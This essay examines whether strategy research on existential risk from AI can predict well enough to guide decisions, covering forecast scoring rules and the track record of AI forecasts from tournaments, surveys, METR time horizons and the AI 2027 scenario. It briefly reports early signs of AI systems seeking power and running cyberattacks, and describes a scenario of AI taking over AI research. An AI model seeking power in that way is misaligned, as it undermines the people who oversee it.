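# Strategy research on existential risk from AI: can it predict well enough to guide decisions?

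## What is strategy research on existential risk, and why is its value disputed?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Strategy research on existential risk is the study of which actions would lower that risk the most. It comes before direct work on prevention, such as designing a vaccine or testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour. A strategy researcher asks whether money should go to the vaccine or the tests, whether either could make matters worse, and how many years remain to do them.

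The work developed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at the University of Oxford. Much of it now concerns AI. In *Macrostrategy research*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated work of this kind on AI. They write about how a sudden acceleration in AI progress might unfold, which dangers others have overlooked, and how to rank the known ones. Almost none of them can check their conclusions against events any time soon, and critics argue that nobody predicts this domain well enough for the conclusions to be useful.

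### The levels of research

In a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal." They wrote the post for Convergence, a new organisation that planned to do such research. They kept the definition loose on purpose because the concept itself is loose. The concept becomes clearer when compared with related ones.

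Values research is roughly ethics, the study of what is worth wanting, and it produces goals such as "minimise existential risk". Strategy researchers take that goal as given and look for the best plan to achieve it. For example, they might work out how to split resources between AI and engineered pandemics, given how likely each disaster is and how soon it might come. Tactics researchers work on one piece of the plan. If the plan calls for less competitive pressure around human-level AI, they might study how the American and Chinese governments could come to trust each other on AI development. Implementation is the final stage, when people lobby, build or fund something. The line between strategy and tactics is blurry.

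Two other kinds of research support all of these levels. Informing research studies what the world is like, for example how likely a given catastrophe is. Improvement research looks for ways to do the other research better, such as sounder methods or models borrowed from other fields. Much of what people call strategy research is informing research done with a plan in mind, and the paper counts it as strategy research.

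A funder with no worked-out plan still acts on an implicit one, perhaps something as crude as "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that", which the paper gives as an example of a naive model that can do harm. So a person who gives up on strategy research still makes predictions but stops examining them.

*Macrostrategy* is strategy research on the largest questions about humanity's long-term future, and *AI strategy* is strategy research on existential risk from AI. A *crucial consideration* is an argument or fact that would overturn a plan's priorities if the planners took it into account. *Strategic uncertainty* means not knowing which actions help, which do nothing and which do harm.

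### Bostrom's case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute, had already made a case for this work in a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Rozendal and colleagues quote. He argued that analysis has an especially high expected value when people are uncertain about the central questions, not just the details. "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign," he wrote.

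The sign of an action's effect, meaning whether it reduces or increases the risk, matters most. If we knew that a public campaign about the dangers of AI would do some good, learning how much might change its budget but not whether to run it. But suppose the campaign might either make companies more careful or convince governments that AI is a weapon they must build first. Then the decision to run it at all depends on whether it would help or harm, and a wrong guess could mean funding a campaign that increases the risk.

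The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 29* records a further reason Bostrom had for favouring strategic analysis. A discovery mostly makes some piece of knowledge available sooner. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, an earlier answer gains little, and later generations (or machines) will be better placed to find it. But questions about AI safety have a deadline. He therefore favoured time-sensitive projects that look good across many scenarios and moral views, and where extra effort makes a large difference. The two he picked out were strategic analysis and building up a body of capable people who can act on its findings.

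One participant in the reading group doubted the preference for plans that look good across many scenarios. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives no bonus for robustness, so the preference looks like mere dislike of uncertainty. The participant did see a possible defence. If people tend to overrate the benefits of their own projects and underrate the harms, fragile plans will look better than they are, and preferring robust ones corrects the error.

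### The 2019 argument, step by step

Rozendal and colleagues extended Bostrom's point from AI to existential risk in general. They described strategic clarity as knowing who the relevant actors are, what actions are open to them, how the future might develop from each, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to rank the plans, and that no important consideration is missing. They judged that the field had only a basic understanding of each of these.

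They inferred from this that there is valuable information to gain. They pointed to earlier finds, such as the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, each of which changed what people in the field worked on. They also listed open questions whose answers would shift priorities, including how widely the risk is spread across causes, when a rapid AI takeoff would happen, and whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. They acknowledged that ignorance shows an answer would be worth having, but not that anyone can get it with reasonable effort. On that point they offered only their belief that some attempts can succeed, adding that it is hard to tell beforehand which.

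The alternative to research is to learn by trying things. Someone who approaches the wrong policymakers, or the right ones clumsily, may make governments less likely to ever take existential risk seriously, and may be unable to undo the damage. Rozendal and his coauthors argued that research is safer because its recommendations are general and far from implementation, which gives people time to catch mistakes. When a commenter pointed out that interviewing officials or studying how a government works is both informative and fairly safe, Rozendal agreed and narrowed the claim. He said the danger lies in trying to change one's surroundings without understanding them, and that merely engaging with them can be very valuable.

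Even the narrower claim that research is safe is doubtful. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* was a high-level work that forecast imminent global famine. 80,000 Hours cites it as a discouraging precedent because governments acted on fears of overpopulation. Many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of receiving water, ration cards and medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. It is hard to say how much of this the book itself caused, but harmful policies followed soon after its big-picture prediction, which was wrong.

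Rozendal and colleagues proposed a model in which, as a field matures, the total value produced by research at each level follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

- In the early phase two things hold progress back. The level above is still unsettled (there is little use planning for a goal one may abandon), and the questions themselves are tangled and vague, so researchers must first do what the authors call disentanglement: clarifying concepts and finding out what the central questions are.
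- In the middle phase researchers can tell relevant questions from irrelevant ones, each good piece of work suggests several more, and value grows exponentially.
- In the late phase the big questions are either solved or plainly intractable, and effort does more good one level down.

Their rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", which they took to be strategy. The rule is only about where the next unit of effort should go, and they wanted some people to keep working on ethics and others to start on tactics.

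The S-curve is plausible, but no data support it, and it makes a weaker case for more strategy research than it seems to. The value of a little more research is the slope of the curve, which is shallow while a field is immature. So the field's youth doesn't show that the next project will be valuable unless the field is also about to enter the steep part and there is time to climb it. A field with intractable questions would also look to its researchers much like one that is still getting started.

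The 2019 paper acknowledges that the sooner one expects an event such as human-level AI, the better it is to act on today's best guess instead of building a strategy from the top down. Its authors were unsure of the dates and reluctant to act as if little time remained. The worry is now more concrete. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the predicted dangers seem to be starting, including early signs of AI systems seeking power and AI-run cyberattacks, so one might deal with those first and leave speculative questions for later. It answers that nobody knows which risks will prove most urgent, so a few people should keep looking ahead.

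Rozendal and colleagues also named three ways strategy research can do harm. First, it can create information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. A map of possible catastrophes may inspire somebody malicious, and a published plan helps anyone who wants to thwart it. Second, it can cause strategic confusion, either because bad work crowds out good work or because exaggerated uncertainty makes careful people hold back while careless ones take the lead. Third, it can waste money and talent. Rozendal and colleagues thought it very likely that a number of projects do this, but hard to tell which, because few consequences can be traced to a particular piece of research.

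### The objection from prediction

The sharpest challenge came from a commenter on the copy of the post at LessWrong, a discussion forum. The commenter asked why anyone should expect strategy research to be valuable, since it is worthless if it is intractable and people have a "fundamental lack of predictive ability" about most of the areas from which existential risks arise. A plan depends on claims about what will happen if somebody does something, so if those claims are no better than chance, neither is the plan, however carefully it was reasoned. The commenter was also puzzled that anyone would want more strategy research done in public.

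Kristoffersson, who was Convergence's chief executive and a co-author, replied that strategy research is how people get better at predicting, and that he and his co-authors were not recommending just anything that resembles it.

This is a fine statement of purpose, but it assumes that research in this domain can succeed, which is the point in dispute. More effort does not improve accuracy in every field. Astrologers have studied their subject for millennia without getting better at prediction, while weather forecasters improved a great deal, partly because they could check each forecast against the next day's weather. Strategy researchers get little feedback of that kind. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, argues in *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* that lack of feedback is a very hard part of strategic thinking, and that it can be difficult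 to tell whether one's own reasoning is nonsense. In the discussion of the 2019 post, one of its authors conceded that companies can test their strategies against profit, while organisations working on existential risk have no equivalent. Somebody else in the LessWrong thread asked the critic how one would recognise successful strategy research done in private, and took the scarcity of standout results as strong evidence that either nobody was doing it or it was not working. Another commenter suspected that this style of research had nearly run out of crucial considerations it could reliably find.

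Still, the objection is weaker than it first appears, because predictive ability comes in degrees. When someone in the same thread remarked that we are as clueless about the effects of inaction as of action, the response was that one needs a model that is "at least somewhat predictive", which requires much less than foresight. The crux (the question whose answer would change the mind of one side or both) is then how accurate predictions about AI are, whether they can improve, and how accurate they need to be to beat the unexamined guesses people would otherwise act on.

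### What a strategy has to predict

A strategy for AI needs predictions of several kinds, and they differ in how well anyone can test them.

The most familiar predictions are timelines, which estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A six-year programme to train new researchers makes sense if the critical systems are fifteen years away, but very little sense if they are three years away. A timeline can in principle be tested when its date arrives, provided the forecaster described the ability precisely enough. Other predictions concern what happens next, such as whether progress speeds up once AI can do AI research, or whether the systems keep to the aims their makers intended. Forecasters lack a good *reference class* for these predictions, a set of past cases from which to estimate a probability, because nothing quite like these events has happened.

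The plan depends most directly on a third kind, the difference an action makes. Written out, it is

effect of the action = P(catastrophe if we act) − P(catastrophe if we do not).

An action helps if existential risk with it minus existential risk without it is negative. Bostrom thought people often do not know the sign of this difference. It is also the hardest quantity to check, because nobody can observe the world both with and without the action. A person could be well informed about timelines and still get the sign wrong.

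### How to grade a forecast

Testing forecasts requires a scoring rule, because a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is not simply wrong if the day stays dry. Meteorologists had argued over the problem for more than half a century before Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its usual modern form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

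If the forecast is 70% and the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the event fails to happen, it is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for "knows nothing" on yes-or-no questions. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large. Published figures are easy to misread for that reason.)

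A single score means little, so evaluators average the scores of many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, and seven happen. The average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If the forecaster had said 90% each time, the average would have been worse, at 0.25, and at 100% it would have been 0.30. Statisticians call this scoring rule *proper* because honest probabilities get the best score on average.

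The ten forecasts in the example are also well *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another who correctly gives half the days a 10% chance of rain and the other half 50% is just as well calibrated and scores a better 0.17. Organisers of forecasting tournaments use scores like these to identify *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within a short time.

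The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Lower is better, though some authors omit the minus sign, which makes higher better. The two rules mostly agree on everyday questions but differ at extreme probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

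The difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, a tenfold disagreement that could easily reverse a funder's priorities. If the catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, almost the same, while their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. If it does not happen, both rules give both forecasters nearly perfect scores, and it would take a great many comparable cases to tell them apart. There is no such series for human extinction, and no one would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Any assessment of how well people predict AI therefore has to start with shorter-term questions that have already resolved.

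## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months they answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, some of them about extinction. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they debated in four stages, with incentives both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

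### Three years ahead

Four of the outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

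| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so if the questions were independent, someone who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI should now favour the experts' by 65 to 1. The evidence for the experts is a good deal weaker than that because all four results had the same cause, which was that large language models improved faster than most people in the tournament expected.

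The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert expected 0.60 million.

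Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, matching the third percentile of tournament participants.

The institute also compared the participants with two rules that need no expertise, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither, which weakens the case for basing plans on a typical expert's judgment. The questions favoured the rules, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that move slowly. On AI scores, which moved fast, a no-change forecast would have been badly wrong.

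The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Weak evidence suggests it also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to a general audience, collected forecasts from 421 people of where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, later worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, to compare the median forecasts with the results.

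Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not representative of any wider group. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

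| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
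| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The scores in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out while the survey was open. The FrontierMath forecast is therefore a little less impressive than it looks, since a respondent who had seen o3's results needed to predict a rise from 24% rather than 2%. That forecast was still very close to the actual score, as was the one for RE-Bench.

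Among the benchmarks, forecasters were most clearly wrong about Cybench, where they underestimated scores. Epoch AI read the written reasoning of a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some respondents judged by how hard the test seemed, without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench, partly because they expected companies to train hard for a test whose results companies liked to advertise.

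The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do so, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. A question about a fourth category, persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but these forecasts show no sign of skill.

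Respondents made their largest error on revenue, guessing about half the true number despite having unusually high expectations of AI. This was partly because the survey's starting figure was outdated. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the companies were at about $6.4 billion by December. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

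### The expert panel and METR's yardstick

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters, along with members of the public for comparison. In spring 2026, LEAP asked them about the *time horizon*, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

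*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80%, so a model with an 80% horizon of three hours should succeed four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than the person.

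When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and come close to the other two.

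Extending the trend line would have done better here too. A few weeks earlier, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to around six hours by the end of December. The panel's median was close to half that.

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its old chart with one based on much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is probably for 50% success, METR's usual headline measure,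 so it can't be compared directly with the panel's 3.4 hours. Extrapolations from the older chart imply an 80% horizon of between six and nine hours. If they are right, models have roughly reached the eight-hour mark, which the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

Forecasts graded against METR's time horizons are affected by errors in those horizons, which are large. METR warned in May that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves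 could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by ten is also not equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new chart relies mostly on estimates of how long people would take, because few people are willing to time experts on tasks that take weeks.

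### Grading scenarios

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence, an ability far beyond any human's, during 2027. The scenario includes many numerical predictions so that people can check it. Two of its authors did so in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They converted each numerical prediction into a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means that events are keeping pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

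For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, while OpenAI reached that valuation by October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so it happened at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

The two authors found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how the predictions are combined. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute (the computing power used to train AI), revenue or benchmark scores, and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the details. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

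The reason is that seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all seven had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight had 0.5. The direct average is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.73. If the eight belong to four categories, the average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6. The AI Futures Project preferred the category average because most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. That is a sensible reason, and the authors disclosed the alternative, but they were grading their own work and the choice moved the grade by up to 25 points or so. (This time it moved it down.)

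Progress in coding was similarly ambiguous. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the trajectory the forecasting model produced, but at 0.66 times when measured against the published curve, which contained an error. SWE-bench scores were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate of overall progress to about 75% of the predicted pace.

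Several people have checked the forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. After a year, Nathan Delisle found its predicted pace of progress in compute and algorithms roughly right. At the two-year mark, a scorecard of its eight main claims rated three on track, one wrong, two still open and two too early to grade. The three on track were that models would outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and that investment would rise sharply. Investment grew even faster than Aschenbrenner expected, but revenue lagged. He had sketched about $100 billion a year, and Jamie Harris's review in March 2026 put the most generous count at around $60 billion.

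The claim marked wrong was Aschenbrenner's prediction that freely downloadable models would fall behind, leaving American companies with a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the best American ones. A narrower version of the claim, that the very best models would stay proprietary, is true. But his policy programme, which put great weight on protecting the laboratories' secrets, depends on the broad version. His trend forecasts therefore held up well, but a premise of his strategy did not. Scorecards tend to hide this because numerical claims are the easiest to grade.

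### How timelines have moved

Most timeline forecasts have yet to resolve, but we can track how they change. New versions of the *AI 2027* timeline forecasts have come out often enough to do this.

AI 2027 had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up, was late 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median up to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his earlier by a similar amount. They cited a faster trend in METR's time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6, which led Kokotajlo to cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

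In August they reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly further. They had also come to distrust time horizons as a guide because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

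In November, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so that guess implies progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution.

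Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI progress. By this they meant AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

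The same post acknowledges that in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more in November. That is about as bad a miss as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold, even though it came from specialists looking three months ahead rather than generalists looking three years ahead. They were partly wrong about the present, because AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's work considerably in August and outsiders could not see it.

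Alternatively, the forecasts may have been roughly right in August and wrong in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, calling it proprietary. One sceptic of an imminent intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that greater spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, though METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also criticised the forecasters, but because he thought many of them were late in accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He had a point about how low expectations had been. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI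 in 2027*, he notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Other forecasters also moved their dates in both directions. During 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the community on the prediction site Metaculus pushed back their dates for human-level AI, while Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours brought his forward. Between January and April 2026, in one set of people with at least two dated forecasts, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Their definitions differ, so the directions of these changes can be compared but the sizes cannot. The LEAP panellists' views changed less. On a ten-point scale of how important a technology is, the experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from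 7.50 to 7.89.

### Benchmarks and the world outside them

The AI Digest survey suggests that people forecast benchmark scores better than they forecast effects on society. Four of the five benchmark forecasts were fairly close, while the revenue forecast was off by a factor of two and the public concern forecast by a factor of three. Epoch AI thinks this is because forecasters have plenty of benchmark data to extrapolate from but much less data on real-world effects.

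I would not call the pattern a law, and neither the XPT nor *AI 2027* fits it neatly.

The XPT participants also forecast benchmarks, and did so badly. One of the best predictions in *AI 2027* was OpenAI's revenue, and one of the worst was a benchmark score. The AI Digest respondents may have done well because they looked only one year ahead, followed AI closely, or were lucky, and one survey isn't enough to tell which.

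The gap between tests and real work is easier to show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's older chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, and those in the original *AI 2027* trajectory are more than 100 times longer.

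Some of this gap was predictable. METR's timings come from people new to the task, and somebody who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. If real work improved as quickly as benchmark scores, a hundredfold gap would close in fewer than seven doublings, a delay of about two years. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Results on METR's new tasks point the same way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of them useful. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, which is also where forecasters have the most data.

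Forecasts were too low for the Olympiad, Cybench, revenue, biological risk and the speed-up at Anthropic, but too high for SWE-bench, public concern and most of the quantities in *AI 2027*. We therefore can't correct a forecast about AI just by assuming that things will go faster, or slower, than predicted.

### From one year to ten

A strategy that includes training researchers or negotiating treaties depends on forecasts of the next ten years. Accurate one-year forecasts are of limited help here, because forecasts that differ greatly over the long run can be nearly identical for the first year.

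In early 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over one year, the horizon would grow about 4.5-fold at the old rate and eightfold at the new one, a difference of a factor of 1.8. That is smaller than the 2.3-fold error that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans can introduce, so a year of data may not be enough to tell which forecast is wrong. Over ten years, the two rates would differ by a factor of nearly 300, though no one expects either trend to continue unchanged for that long.

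In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. In the XPT, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. So a forecaster's accuracy on last year's questions is little reason to accept or reject their view of the next decade.

As a result, forecasters still disagree widely. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. In November Lifland and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The two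 definitions are similar, but the forecasts are about two decades apart.

A one-year record can support a plan only if someone revises the plan every year. Even yearly revision is demanding for the planner. A funder who based a three-year training programme on Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 would have had reason to shorten the programme in April and, by November, to wonder whether it would finish in time.

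The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will be the first test of the same people's forecasts over eight years. One of them is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

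## How accurate are forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of long-range forecasts by collecting predictions from decades ago and counting how many came true. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He concluded that we can learn little from the old predictions, mostly because nobody can grade them properly.

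### Why old predictions are hard to grade

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964 forecasters expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" to come into use between 1971 and 1991. The network that became the internet grew throughout that period, so the grade depends on what "wide" means. The forecast was right if thousands of users are enough, but more than a decade too early if it takes a billion.

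Some forecasts are precise but hard to check because good data are missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 or over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15 rather than 14.

Old forecasts also seldom came with probabilities, so we often can't tell whether the forecaster was well calibrated or overconfident. Suppose half of someone's predictions came true. If they gave each one a 50% chance, they were well calibrated and their Brier score is 0.25. If they gave each one 90%, they were badly overconfident and their score is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41.

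Most old exercises also lack a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extrapolation, to show how hard the predictions were. Without one, an excellent record may only reflect predictions of near-certainties, such as further growth in world population. Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to try hard, because as far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises went back to check the results.

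The large studies that do exist have similar problems. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a study in which Fye and coworkers graded technology forecasts. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further did. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the period it covered, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 passed if the event came between 2004 and 2016. The long-range forecasts did worse even though this rule gave them more room for error. However, Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up modelled on this study and found that the follow-up often graded forecasts oddly, because it treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen. He advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

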